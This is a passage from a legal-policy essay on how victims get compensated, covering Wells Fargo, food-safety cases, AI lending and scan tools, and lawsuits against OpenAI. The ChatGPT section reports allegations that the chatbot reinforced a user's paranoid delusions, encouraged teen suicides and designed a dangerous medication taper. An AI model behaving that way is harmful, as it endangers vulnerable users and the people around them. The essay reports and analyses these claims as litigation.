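| 2020 | Justice Department and SEC | $3 billion | Government, with $500 million for investors |

The 2016 penalties came to $185 million, 74 times the refunds that the bureau expected. The ratio is high partly because most of the unauthorised accounts never incurred a fee. About 85,000 of the deposit accounts did, and those fees came to roughly $2 million, or $24 an account. The ratio can therefore be high even when a regulator orders a bank to return every improper fee.

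But customers lost more than fees, because an unwanted credit card application can lower a customer's credit score and make a later mortgage or car loan more expensive. The private settlement compensated customers for that kind of damage as well as for fees, and it covered accounts going back to 2002. It totaled $142 million, more than 50 times the refunds expected in 2016. Some of the difference reflects the longer period, but customers clearly gained from having a second route to compensation that covered more kinds of loss.

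Investors were due $980 million from the shareholders' settlement and the SEC's share of the 2020 payment, about seven times what the customers' class action paid. Investors' losses were larger and easier to calculate from the share price. The states' $575 million also covered other misconduct, such as charging borrowers for car insurance they didn't need.

Some penalties do reach victims. The consumer bureau pays the penalties it collects into a fund for people whom other defendants can't afford to compensate, so the $100 million from Wells Fargo could help the victims of a bankrupt lender. The fund is a useful backup, but it depends on the bureau continuing to win penalties.

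### How an arbitration clause changed the private case

The customers' class action against Wells Fargo nearly ended before the scandal became national news. They filed it in May 2015, shortly after the city sued. Wells Fargo invoked the arbitration clauses in the agreements customers had signed when opening their genuine accounts. The customers replied that they could not have agreed to terms for accounts they never opened. In September 2015 a federal judge sent the dispute to arbitration anyway, because the agreements let the arbitrator decide which disputes they covered.

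That would have left a customer who had lost $24 with little chance of getting the money back. Arbitration proceeds one person at a time, and few people will spend days trying to recover so little. An arbitration clause therefore hurts customers most when many of them each lose a small amount, which is the pattern to expect when one faulty model makes the same mistake about thousands of customers.

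The customers appealed. In September 2016 Wells Fargo settled with public authorities, and angry hearings in Congress and the chief executive's resignation followed. The bank agreed to settle the class action in March 2017, initially for $110 million, although it was still invoking arbitration clauses against other customers. Public enforcement probably led it to settle, since it had a court ruling in its favour and little legal reason to pay so much.

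An arbitration clause does not bind an agency that has not signed it, so Los Angeles and the consumer bureau could sue in court regardless of what the customers had agreed to. For people with small claims, a public case is therefore a backup when an arbitration clause, the most common obstacle to a private case, keeps them out of court.

In July 2017 the consumer bureau issued a rule that would have stopped financial companies from using arbitration clauses to block class actions. Congress repealed it that autumn, after the vice president broke a tie in the Senate. The bureau can't issue a substantially similar rule unless a new law allows it. Customers who have accepted such a clause therefore depend heavily on public agencies.

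### When a model refuses a loan

Suppose Ruth applies to refinance a $30,000 student loan, and a lender using an AI model rejects her. She keeps her old loan, which has an interest rate three percentage points higher, and pays about $900 more in the first year. This is a pure economic loss, so negligence law will probably not help her, but the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act might. It bans lenders from discriminating on grounds such as race, sex and national origin, and it lets a rejected applicant sue for her losses. It also requires the lender to tell her the main reasons for a refusal.

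That notice gives her an advantage over the patient whose scan an AI tool misread, because the patient might never hear of the tool. But reasons such as "insufficient income" don't show how the model treated other applicants. To show discrimination, she needs data on thousands of them. To recover her $900, she must also show that a fair model would have approved her.

A state attorney general is better placed to get the data. In July 2025 Massachusetts announced a settlement with Earnest, an online student lender, over its automated underwriting. The state alleged that one of Earnest's models used the average default rate at an applicant's college, which put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage. It also alleged that Earnest automatically rejected some applicants because of their immigration status and failed to test its models for unfair results. Some of Earnest's refusal notices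 allegedly gave inaccurate reasons, which would have left applicants with little idea why they had been refused.

Earnest agreed to pay the state $2.5 million, test its models and report on how it governs them. The testing and reporting should help future applicants, but a payment to the state does not by itself compensate past applicants the model rejected. It would also be hard to calculate what each of them lost, because there is no record of the loan a better model would have given them.

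### Who can still order redress

The consumer bureau was the obvious federal agency to bring such cases, because it can order refunds and damages as well as penalties. The Trump administration tried to cut up to 90 per cent of its staff. After courts blocked that attempt, the Justice Department submitted a revised plan in March 2026. An appeals court blocked that plan too, which would have cut about two thirds of the workforce (Reuters, *US appeals court blocks Trump admin from enacting new plans to slash*, 2026). In July 2026 a federal judge approved an agreement between the bureau and its union that puts mass layoffs on hold until the Senate confirms a permanent director (Berry, *CFPB job cuts frozen until a new director is confirmed*, 2026).

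The freeze protects jobs, but staff can't help customers unless the bureau's leaders bring cases. In January 2025 the bureau sued Capital One, alleging that the bank had cost savers more than $2 billion in interest by keeping them in an outdated account. The bureau dropped the case the following month, under new leadership. New York's attorney general sued the bank over the same accounts in May, when private claimants were already suing. The redundancy worked here as Landau would have hoped, because the other claims continued after the federal case ended.

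Other federal agencies can also order a bank to compensate customers. The OCC, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC can require restitution from the banks they supervise, though usually only if the bank unjustly enriched itself or acted recklessly. But a policy change can affect all the federal agencies at once. Many cases against lending models rely on disparate impact, the theory that a rule can be illegal because it puts a protected group at an unjustified disadvantage, even if nobody intended that. An executive order in April 2025 told federal agencies to move away from the theory. The OCC stopped examining banks for disparate impact that July, and in November the consumer bureau proposed to remove the theory from its rules on credit discrimination. Having four federal agencies helps Ruth little if all of them have stopped looking for the kind of discrimination she suffered.

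States are the more independent backup, because their attorneys general answer to different voters and can use state law. How much they can do depends partly on the lender's charter. Massachusetts could demand records from Earnest before deciding whether to sue. A state attorney general can sue a national bank to enforce state lending laws that federal law does not displace, but the Supreme Court held in 2009 that the attorney general can't subpoena the bank on the state's own authority. In that case, New York had wanted records to investigate racial discrimination in mortgages. A state that suspects a national bank's AI model discriminates in the same way may therefore have to sue before it can see the model's decisions.

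## Food safety: many inspectors, few compensated victims

In the United States, 15 federal agencies share responsibility for food safety, and the law is relatively favorable to people who sue over contaminated food. But very few of those who fall ill are compensated. Someone with food poisoning often can't tell which meal caused it, whereas a bank customer can usually find an improper fee on a statement.

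### Two agencies and a frozen pizza

The FDA oversees nearly 80 per cent of the food supply, including fruit, vegetables, dairy products and most seafood. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) oversees meat, poultry and processed egg products. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, has criticised this fragmented system for more than four decades. GAO's *Food Safety* (2017) gives the example of frozen pizza, which the FDA oversees if it is topped with cheese and the USDA oversees if it has meat on it.

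How often inspectors visit a food factory depends heavily on which agency regulates it. USDA inspects a meat-processing plant at least once per shift, while the FDA has to inspect a domestic food factory only once every three or five years, depending on the risk. According to GAO's *Food Safety* (2025), the FDA had 432 investigators for about 200,000 food facilities at home and abroad, though states do some inspections on its behalf. USDA had about 6,500 inspection staff for 7,100 plants.

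The FDA missed even its own, lower targets. Between 2018 and 2023 it carried out an average of 917 foreign inspections a year, about 5 per cent of its target. If nobody inspects a factory, there is no inspection report for a victim to use in court. GAO blames fragmentation for inconsistent oversight, poor coordination and wasted resources. In 2017 it asked the White House to write a national strategy, and in January 2025 officials still had no plans to write one.

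### The 2010 egg recall

In August 2010, Wright County Egg and another Iowa producer recalled more than 500 million eggs that might have contained *Salmonella*. Health authorities linked the eggs to more than 1,900 reported illnesses. Several authorities could have noticed the problem at Wright County Egg before the recall.

Under a 1999 plan, the FDA was responsible for henhouses and the USDA's food safety service for the plants that packed the eggs. The FDA had never visited Wright County's henhouses, according to *USDA Controls Over Shell Egg Inspections* (2012), an audit by the USDA's Office of Inspector General. The FDA's safety rule for large egg farms had taken effect only that July.

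Mundy and Tomson (2010) reported in the Wall Street Journal that USDA graders worked at a Wright packing plant seven days a week, overseeing labels such as "Grade A". The graders noted bugs 30 times in the three months before the outbreak, according to CBS News' *USDA Report Cites Egg Farm for "Bugs" 30 Times*, but they were not allowed into the henhouses 50 feet away. A spokesman for the grading service told Investigate Midwest, in *Cracks in the system* (2013), "We look strictly at the quality of the egg, not the safety".

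Iowa's agriculture department also visited in April, for 15 minutes. CBS News reported that the department thought a full inspection unnecessary because a "full time USDA inspector" was on site, but that person was a grader. Iowa did less because it believed USDA was already doing inspections, which is the kind of shirking Sagan worried about among guards at nuclear sites.

Two other parts of USDA knew more than the graders did. Its animal-health laboratory learned more than four months before the recall that samples from the henhouses had tested positive for *Salmonella*. That was probably a few weeks before people began to fall ill, around 1 May. Two weeks before the recall, a USDA auditor checking the hens' welfare saw signs of rodents and heaps of manure in the henhouses, which the FDA later named as the probable cause of the contamination. Neither the laboratory nor the auditor told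 the FDA, because no rule required them to.

The laboratory had promised its customers confidentiality. Its officials told the inspector general that if only their laboratory had to report positive tests, egg companies would probably send their samples elsewhere. Because companies could forum shop in this way, a reporting rule would have to cover every laboratory to be very effective. The officials said they would accept such a rule.

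The FDA inspected the farm only after the recall. Marler's *Wright County Egg's First ever 483 Inspection Report* lists the findings, including manure piled four to eight feet high that had pushed open the doors of the pits below the hens. The inspector general concluded that the missing information might have limited the recall and the illnesses. That caution seems right, because a positive sample from a henhouse doesn't prove that the eggs are contaminated. But a positive sample would have given the FDA a good reason to visit.

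The agencies signed new agreements on sharing information in 2011. In January 2025 another GAO report, also called *Food Safety* (2025), still recommended that two USDA services update their agreement on who deals with harmful bacteria.

### Who received money from the egg case

The company behind Wright County Egg pleaded guilty to federal crimes in 2014, including bribing a USDA inspector to release eggs that had failed quality checks. In 2015 a judge fined it $6.79 million, which went to the government, and ordered it to pay about $83,000 in restitution. The fine was about 80 times the restitution, close to the ratio of penalties to expected refunds in the first Wells Fargo settlement. Victims received more than the restitution, though, because the company also settled civil claims, mostly in private.

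Victims had little hope of compensation from the authorities that had missed the problem. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the US government for its employees' negligence, but not over decisions that the law leaves to an official's judgement. Since no rule obliged the laboratory or the auditor to warn the FDA, a claim based on their silence would probably have failed. Patients could at least sue PIP's certifier, because it was a private company. Adding public inspectors makes it more likely that one will notice a danger, but it doesn't usually give victims anyone else to sue.

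A 2024 outbreak shows how a second authority can succeed where the first fails. Food Safety Magazine reported that *Listeria* in deli meat from a Boar's Head plant in Virginia made 61 people ill and killed ten of them. State inspectors were standing in for USDA at the plant. Two years earlier, federal inspectors had warned of "major deficiencies" there that could pose an "imminent threat", according to a news report republished by the Office of Rep. McClellan (2024). But the recall began only after Maryland's health department found *Listeria* in a sample of the meat, according to Meat+Poultry's *USDA reports Boar’s Head plant with inadequate sanitation practices*. Maryland had no responsibility for the plant. It could find the contamination without knowing the plant's history because it tested the food, while the other inspectors examined the building.

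### What juries award

Someone who can identify the food that made her ill has a fairly strong case. Strict liability applies to food sold commercially, though states differ on which sellers it covers. Marler's *Serving Up Trouble* calls strict liability a plaintiff's best weapon. Contamination will often count as a manufacturing defect, because the seller never meant the food to contain bacteria. The victim can then avoid the argument over alternative designs that Ruth faces over her scan.

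Even so, most plaintiffs who reach a jury lose. In a USDA report, *Product Liability and Microbial Foodborne Illness*, Buzby, Frenzen and Rasco (2001) studied 175 jury verdicts from 1988 to 1997. Plaintiffs won 55, or 31.4 per cent, and the median award was $25,560 in 1998 dollars, roughly $50,000 today. The USDA magazine *Amber Waves* (2004) grouped the verdicts by severity of illness. The last column is the average over all cases, with losses counted as zero.

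| Severity of illness | Verdicts | Won by plaintiff | Average award per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 6 | 66.7% | $183,053 |
| Hospitalised and survived | 60 | 31.7% | $44,713 |
| Other | 109 | 29.4% | $32,563 |
| All | 175 | 31.4% | $41,888 |

Based on the overall figures, winners received about $133,000 on average, five times the median, so a few received very large awards and most received far less. There were too few death cases to say much about their win rate.

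Newer data look similar. *Penalties for Foodborne Illness* covers 511 jury trials between 1979 and 2014. Plaintiffs won 34.8 per cent of them, and the median award was $32,264. Plaintiffs did better if the victim was a child or if someone had identified the bacterium. They won less often against rich defendants but received more when they did win.

Trials are a small and unrepresentative sample of claims. The USDA Economic Research Service suggested that perhaps 95 per cent of claims end in confidential settlements, and companies have good reason to settle the ones they expect to lose. Buzby and Frenzen (1999), in *Food Safety and Product Liability*, examined 294 cases and found that firms paid compensation in 56 per cent of them, well above the win rate at trial.

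That paper also estimates that fewer than 1 in 10,000 food poisoning cases lead to litigation. The estimate is rough and more than 25 years old. Buzby and colleagues cautioned in 2001 that nobody knows how many people seek compensation, because companies don't publish complaints or private settlements. But even if the estimate were too low by a factor of 100, 99 per cent of victims would still not sue.

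### Why most victims never claim

Suppose Ruth eats eggs at a diner on Monday and a chicken salad at work on Tuesday, and gets sick from *Salmonella* on Thursday. Symptoms can begin six hours to six days after infection, so either meal or a dozen others could be responsible. With *Listeria*, she might have to remember what she ate up to six weeks earlier. By the time she wonders which food made her sick, she has probably thrown away any leftovers.

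She may not even have proof that it was *Salmonella*, because no laboratory will test her if she stays at home until she feels better. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) estimates that 29 *Salmonella* illnesses from food occur for each one a laboratory detects. At that rate, the 1,900 reported illnesses in the egg outbreak would mean that about 55,000 people fell ill, nearly all of them without a test result to show a court.

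A test result alone doesn't identify the food. About 95 per cent of foodborne illnesses are sporadic, meaning they are not part of a recognised outbreak, so investigators can't compare one victim's meals with another's. If Ruth's illness is sporadic, being able in theory to sue the diner, the distributor or the farm hardly helps her, because she can't show that any of them sold the food that made her ill. This missing fact is a common-cause failure because it defeats all three claims.

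The missing fact also discourages lawyers from taking cases. The USDA Economic Research Service found that plaintiffs who named a specific bacterium or other pathogen won 42 per cent of verdicts, and that their average award per case, again counting losses as zero, was $82,333. Without a named pathogen or illness, the average was $4,554. A lawyer who takes a third of the award, as is common, could expect about $27,000 from the first kind of case and $1,500 from the second, which might not pay for an expert witness. Some of the gap must reflect severity, because very ill people are more likely to be tested. But *Penalties for Foodborne Illness* examined several factors together and still found that identifying the pathogen improved the odds of winning.

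### How public laboratories supply the proof

Public laboratories investigate some victims' illnesses free of charge. If Ruth sees a doctor, a clinical laboratory can test a sample and send the bacteria to a public health laboratory. That laboratory reads the bacteria's complete DNA (whole genome sequencing) and adds the result to PulseNet, a national CDC database. If the DNA closely matches samples from patients in other states, investigators ask all the patients what they ate. If many mention the same brand of eggs, inspectors can test the eggs and the farm.

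Genetic sequencing can show whether a patient has the same strain as other patients or the strain found in a particular food, according to the Association of Public Health Laboratories' *How next generation sequencing is revolutionizing food safety*. The FDA has its own network of public and academic laboratories, GenomeTrakr. The Scientist's *A Critical FDA Program Has Helped Solve Thousands of Foodborne Outbreaks* traces the network to the multistate outbreaks of 2008, when older methods were failing to find the sources.

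Bill Marler, the lawyer who wrote about the egg farm, has sued food companies since a 1993 outbreak at the Jack in the Box hamburger chain. He writes in Food Safety News' *Publisher's Platform* (2026) that proving where bacteria came from used to be slow and "often impossible", and that scientists can now match a patient to a factory 2,000 miles away with near-certainty. Marler earns a living from such cases, but genetic sequencing has very likely helped them. The verdict data can't show how much, because they end in 2014 and the CDC's network didn't fully switch to sequencing until 2019.

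The legal scholar Timothy Lytton, who wrote *Outbreak* (2019), a history of American food safety, describes private food poisoning suits as heavily dependent on these public investigations. The investigation therefore comes first and the lawsuit follows. The CDC cannot order a food company to compensate Ruth, but it can sequence bacteria from hundreds of strangers, which she cannot do herself. With that evidence, she may have a claim that a company would rather settle than fight.

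But the dependence also means her claim can fail because of what a public agency did or didn't do. Some rapid tests identify the bacterium without growing it, which leaves nothing to sequence unless the laboratory takes an extra step. Even when investigators recognise an outbreak, they often can't trace it to one kind of food. For that reason, federal analysts estimating which foods cause illness could use only 34 per cent of 3,996 outbreaks from 1998 to 2022.

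Sometimes the agency knows the source of an outbreak and withholds it from the public. In November 2026 the FDA released its final report on a *Salmonella* outbreak that had made 119 people ill and put 19 in hospital. The FDA attributed the outbreak to a common produce ingredient but redacted its name, according to Beach (2026), in *FDA report withholds information on what produce sickened more than 100*. A week later, Beach (2026), in *FDA withholds key information in outbreak investigation reports*, found that only one of four such reports named the companies involved. Victims can try to get the names through a public records request or a subpoena, but those take time and usually a lawyer, who may be reluctant to take the case without knowing whom to sue.

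### What could do the same job for AI

A genome match can link a patient's illness to a factory because the same organism is in both. Ruth's tumour carries no trace of the software that missed it, so the two can be connected only if someone kept a record. The most useful record would show which version of the tool read her scan, its settings, what it reported, and whether the radiologist saw that report before signing off.

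Ruth could learn from those logs what happened to her own scan. To find a pattern, as PulseNet does, someone would have to compare her case with others. A public laboratory could collect scans with missed tumours from many hospitals and run the same version of the tool on all of them. If the tool kept missing tumours near the heart, Ruth would have evidence of a specific fault that she could not have gathered alone. The developer would have to keep old versions of its software for this to work.

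Current American law gives her only part of this. Federal health privacy rules entitle her to a copy of her medical records, which would probably include the tool's report if the hospital saved it and used it in her care. They don't entitle her to the developer's internal logs, which she can demand only once she has sued. But a company generally has no duty to preserve evidence for a lawsuit it has no reason to expect. Ruth learned of her tumour 11 months after the scan, and routine deletion could have removed the logs by then. In the European Union, a new directive will let courts order defendants to disclose evidence, but only after someone has brought a claim.

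Incident reports are a weaker substitute. Manufacturers and hospitals must report when a medical device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, and the FDA publishes many of these reports without patients' names. They could alert Ruth's lawyer to similar cases. But a missed tumour looks like an ordinary late diagnosis, so the hospital may never realise it has anything to report. Federal law also bars private litigants from using a hospital's own report in a lawsuit, unless whoever made it knew it was false. California's 2025 law on the most advanced AI models requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but it focuses on catastrophic risks and exempts the reports from public records requests.

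One argument for keeping such reports out of court is that a hospital may report less if it expects its report to be used against it, just as the egg companies might have taken their samples to another laboratory. Mandatory reporting reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, since the hospital still has to decide whether the device may have contributed to the harm. Food investigators depend less on companies being candid, because they start with bacteria from patients and can take their own samples from the factory. An AI laboratory that started with patients' scans would have the same advantage.

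It would still help Ruth less than PulseNet helps someone with food poisoning. Evidence that a company's eggs contained the *Salmonella* that made a customer ill nearly proves both the defect and the cause. Ruth could show that a tool missed her tumour without proving either, because even a well-designed tool misses some tumours and an earlier diagnosis might not have helped her.

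## The ChatGPT injury and death suits: the same conduct before many courts

People who say ChatGPT hurt them often have evidence that food poisoning victims lack, because each conversation leaves a written record and the product's maker is known. Their difficulty is mostly legal, because courts have barely begun to decide when a company must pay for what its chatbot tells someone. Since August 2025, bereaved families, injured users and nine states have sued OpenAI over much the same conduct. By early December 2026, none of these cases had led to a verdict or a publicly reported payment to a victim.

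### Who is suing, and what each case could bring

The largest group of private claims is in San Francisco. California lets one judge manage similar lawsuits from different counties through a procedure called coordination. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) combined 12 cases in February 2026 as the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases, Proceeding No. 5431. By 1 December, the group had grown to 33 cases, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

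Most of these plaintiffs allege strict product liability, negligence and wrongful death. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* reports that five of the first eight cases concerned deaths, of people aged 16 to 48. A plaintiff who wins would receive damages for her own loss. Some, including the family of Joshua Enneking, also want the court to order changes to ChatGPT, according to Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group that represents several of the plaintiffs. Several plaintiffs also sue under California's Unfair Competition Law, which gives private claimants only refunds and court orders.

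Other victims have gone to federal court. In April 2026, families sued over a school shooting that February in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. They allege negligence and a defective product, and say that OpenAI had flagged the shooter's account for planning gun violence but never told the authorities (Michigan Public, 2026). Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, counted 30 more complaints that September, from students, teachers and others who were present. Like the foreign PIP patients who claimed in France, these Canadians are suing abroad, probably in part because Canadian courts cap damages for pain and suffering.

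The remaining cases are a proposed class action over children's data and the suits by state attorneys general.

| Cases | Main legal basis | What success would bring |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinated California suits (33) | Product liability, negligence, wrongful death | Damages for each claimant, possibly changes to ChatGPT |
| Tumbler Ridge suits, federal court (37) | Negligence, defective product | Damages for each claimant |
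| *Lyons v. OpenAI*, federal court | Product liability, negligence, wrongful death | Damages over one death, possibly changes to ChatGPT |
| Children's data class action, federal court | Collecting data without parents' consent | OpenAI shares or cash for each child |
| Florida's suit | Unfair-practices statute, common law | Mainly penalties and court orders |
| Eight other states' suits | Mainly deceptive claims about safety, some privacy law | Mainly penalties and court orders |

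### Two estates, two court systems

Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former tech worker, lived with his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, in Greenwich, Connecticut. Police said he killed her and then himself in August 2025 (Fortune, 2025). Both estates allege that Soelberg had spent hundreds of hours talking to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and that it strengthened his delusion that his mother and others were spying on him and trying to kill him.

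First County Bank, the executor of Adams's estate, sued OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman and Microsoft in state court in San Francisco on 11 December 2025. Eighteen days later Emily Lyons, the administrator of Soelberg's estate, sued OpenAI and Altman in federal court in the same city. The estates have different lawyers. The bank's case became one of the 12 in the coordinated proceeding, and OpenAI then asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss or pause the Lyons case.

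OpenAI relied on the Colorado River doctrine, which comes from a 1976 Supreme Court decision. A federal court normally has to hear any case within its power, but the doctrine lets it step aside in exceptional circumstances when a state court is hearing a similar case. OpenAI argued that the second suit was forum shopping and an attempt to recover twice for the same events, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. Lyons replied in March that the two suits were distinct, according to the case history in Law360's *Emily Lyons v. OpenAi Foundation et al*.

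Seeborg refused OpenAI's request on 13 April 2026. According to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*, he accepted that the two estates were making the same legal claims and shared some key facts. But a federal court should step aside only if the state case will resolve the federal one, and he had "substantial doubt" that it would. A jury could find that GPT-4o encouraged violence towards other people without finding that it encouraged self-harm. The claim that OpenAI failed to warn users depends on which risks the company knew or should have known about, and it might have known about one danger but not the other.

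Seeborg also rejected the argument that a pause would keep courts from deciding the dispute piecemeal. He noted that duplicate proceedings are common, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). The ruling lets Lyons continue but does not decide whether OpenAI is liable.

The worry about double recovery seems weak, because there were two deaths. Even if the same relatives inherit from both estates, compensation for Adams's death does not cover Soelberg's.

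Having two courts gives the families some protection against a loss in either one. If OpenAI wins against the bank, Lyons can usually still argue her case, because she was not a party to the bank's. If OpenAI loses, Lyons may be able to stop it from contesting facts that the first jury had to decide, such as whether GPT-4o was defective. The same applies to the bank if the Lyons case is decided first. But the differences that allowed the Lyons case to continue also limit this benefit, since a finding about the risk of violence may have little bearing on the risk of suicide.

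The second court is also not fully independent, because a federal judge who applies California law has to follow the California Supreme Court's reading of it. If that court decided that ChatGPT is a service, both estates would probably lose their strict liability claims, unless Connecticut law governed them.

Adams's estate has the more sympathetic case. She was not using ChatGPT, so OpenAI can hardly blame her for misusing it. But it can blame her son, Soelberg, which could reduce what her estate recovers from OpenAI. California applies several liability to non-economic losses, such as the loss of a parent's company, so each party owes only its own share. Suppose a jury valued those losses at $5 million and assigned 80 per cent of the blame to Soelberg and 20 per cent to OpenAI. OpenAI would owe $1 million, and Adams's estate would have to seek the other $4 million from Soelberg's estate.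 The two estates may therefore end up in a dispute with each other, even though they share an interest in holding OpenAI liable.

Lyons has more control over her case because she doesn't share a judge with 32 other plaintiffs, but her lawyers may have to pay for experts that the coordinated families can share. She also has to persuade a jury to award money over the death of a man who had just killed his mother, and his share of the blame could reduce the award.

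### Is a chatbot a product?

Strict liability applies only to products. In its filings in the coordinated proceeding, OpenAI describes ChatGPT as a "software-based service", according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The families reply that they are suing over design choices, such as a memory that stores personal details and a tendency to agree with whatever the user believes.

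Courts have differed on whether to treat social media as a product. In 2023 a California judge dismissed a negligent design claim because Facebook seemed more like a service than a product. The same year, a federal judge in California declined to classify whole platforms and asked whether each disputed feature resembled a product. The second approach would suit the ChatGPT families better because a court could treat ChatGPT's memory or its parental controls as a product without classifying everything the chatbot writes.

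The leading chatbot ruling so far comes from a federal court in Florida. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son died by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot made by Character.AI, a start-up that lets users talk to invented characters. In October 2024 she sued the company, its two founders and Google in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let her product liability and negligence claims go ahead.

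Lawyers disagree about how much Conway decided. National Law Review reports that she found the chatbot to be a product for these claims, while an article on the legal site Mondaq describes the question as still open. Both are partly right, because Conway treated the app as a product for Garcia's complaints about its design but not for her complaints about the ideas it expressed. Her ruling was also an early one by a single trial judge, so it does not bind the court in San Francisco.

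If the families lose this argument, they can still claim negligence, which also covers services. Because the test for a design defect often resembles negligence, losing strict liability might hurt their case less than the name suggests.

### Section 230 and free speech

Two other defences are more dangerous because either could defeat strict liability and negligence together.

The first is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law that protects online services from liability for publishing information that someone else provided. If a user posts a false accusation on Facebook, the victim can sue the user but usually not Facebook. This rule fits chatbots poorly because the company's own model generates the reply. An AI company could still argue that the reply depends on the user's prompts and on text that other people wrote. Plaintiffs try to avoid the issue by suing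 over design features, a strategy that has worked in some cases against social media companies.

Courts have not settled whether Section 230 protects chatbot companies from claims like these. Character.AI did not raise Section 230 when it asked Conway to dismiss Garcia's case, so her ruling doesn't answer the question, and no appeal court has decided it. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) therefore overstates the case law when it says that courts have rejected Section 230 defences for chatbots.

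Character.AI argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech gives its users a right to receive what the chatbot writes. Conway agreed that the company could invoke its users' rights, but she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the output was protected speech. She later refused to let the company appeal before trial, and the case settled before a higher court could consider the issue. OpenAI can therefore make the same argument to every judge it faces.

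### What caused the death

Even if a family wins all these arguments, it still has to prove that ChatGPT caused the death. Courts traditionally regarded suicide as a person's own free act, which broke the causal link to the defendant's earlier conduct. Many courts now allow a claim if the suicide was foreseeable, or if the defendant's conduct left the person unable to resist the impulse.

The parents of Adam Raine, a Californian who died at 16, allege that ChatGPT coached him to kill himself. In November 2025 OpenAI replied that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that OpenAI also said he had told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts that began several years before he used it. Ruth would face a similar defence over her scan, since her tumour was there before the software missed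 it. Even a complete transcript of what ChatGPT told Raine can't show what he would have done without it.

The family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026, says he had no such history of mental health problems. Tech Justice Law (2026) also describes him as healthy and reports that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause for his death. His lawyers allege that ChatGPT drew him into bleak philosophical conversations and convinced him that life was suffering. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*, his father counts 32 uses of "eudaimonia" (the ancient Greek idea of a good life) and "flourishing" in three sessions. If these facts hold up, his family will find causation easier to prove than Raine's will, though OpenAI will no doubt look for other explanations.

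Four of the first eight plaintiffs also cite the California law that makes it a crime to deliberately aid or encourage suicide. Showing that OpenAI broke this law could help them prove carelessness but not causation, and OpenAI can answer that it never deliberately encouraged anyone.

The Adams and Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs must prove a further step because someone else committed the crime. They have to link the chatbot to the killer's decision, and that decision to the harm to the victim. In September 2026 OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss a suit over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It said it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs may have a better answer to that defence, because they allege that OpenAI had already flagged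 the shooter's account.

Causation may be simpler when the harm comes from specific advice. In October 2026 the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI in a California state court, alleging that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medication that was keeping her alive (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). Doctors can say what usually happens when a patient stops such a drug more precisely than anyone can say how months of conversation affect a teenager's mood.

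### The Character.AI settlements

In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle Garcia's case and suits by families in Colorado, New York and Texas. The settlements are the clearest sign so far that chatbot suits can bring families money, but the terms are confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much the families will receive.

Conway's ruling probably helped, because before it Character.AI could hope to end the case without handing over its internal documents or facing a jury. Having Google as a second defendant may also have helped, since a start-up might not have been able to pay several large awards.

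Garcia's case settled about 15 months after she sued. By December 2026 the Raines had waited about as long without a reported payment. The comparison is rough, but it makes the Raines' opposition to coordination easier to understand.

### What coordination gives and takes

The plaintiffs who asked for coordination expected terabytes of data, many witnesses and the same defences in every case. A bereaved family on its own would struggle to pay experts to study how OpenAI designed and tested GPT-4o. Under coordination, the families can share that work, and OpenAI's engineers can testify once for all of them. Unlike in a class action, each family still has its own claim and would receive its own award. Tech Justice Law welcomed the order in its *Case Update* as a more efficient way to deal with the common questions.

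The February order froze the cases until a coordination judge took over. Until then, no party could ask the court to force the other side to produce evidence, and OpenAI could not continue its challenges to the complaints. Matthew Raine, Adam's father, and First County Bank had opposed coordination. The Raines had the most to lose from a pause because they had sued in August 2025, months before the others. The Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) attributes the objections to one plaintiffs' lawyer.

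OpenAI supported coordination. Like the families, it would save money if it produced its documents and witnesses only once. It would also face fewer judges who might make a damaging ruling. Its attempt to pause the Lyons case fits a preference for a single forum.

Judge Ethan Schulman now oversees the coordinated cases. In large groups of injury suits, a judge commonly selects a few for early trials, and both sides use the verdicts to estimate what the rest are worth. A family whose case goes first gets an answer sooner but risks losing on an untested argument. The other families wait, and may then face pressure to accept a settlement that lawyers negotiated for the whole group. A family can normally refuse, but may then wait years for its own trial.

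Coordination also makes many claims depend on one ruling. Suppose each judge has an even chance of deciding that ChatGPT is a product. If 33 judges decided separately, about half of the families would keep their strict liability claims. If one judge decided for all of them, either every family would keep those claims or none would. Each family's chance is 50 per cent either way, but under coordination a family that loses can't cite a contrary ruling from another court in the group. The plaintiffs who asked for coordination listed avoiding inconsistent rulings among its benefits. Consistency does benefit the court system, but inconsistent rulings may be the best hope for someone with a weak or novel claim.

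This makes the federal suits more valuable. Seeborg or another federal judge could interpret Section 230 or the First Amendment differently before California's appeal courts settle those questions. A law from Congress that displaced state claims against AI companies would also remove the safeguard of having suits in two court systems, since it would apply in both.

### When a state sues

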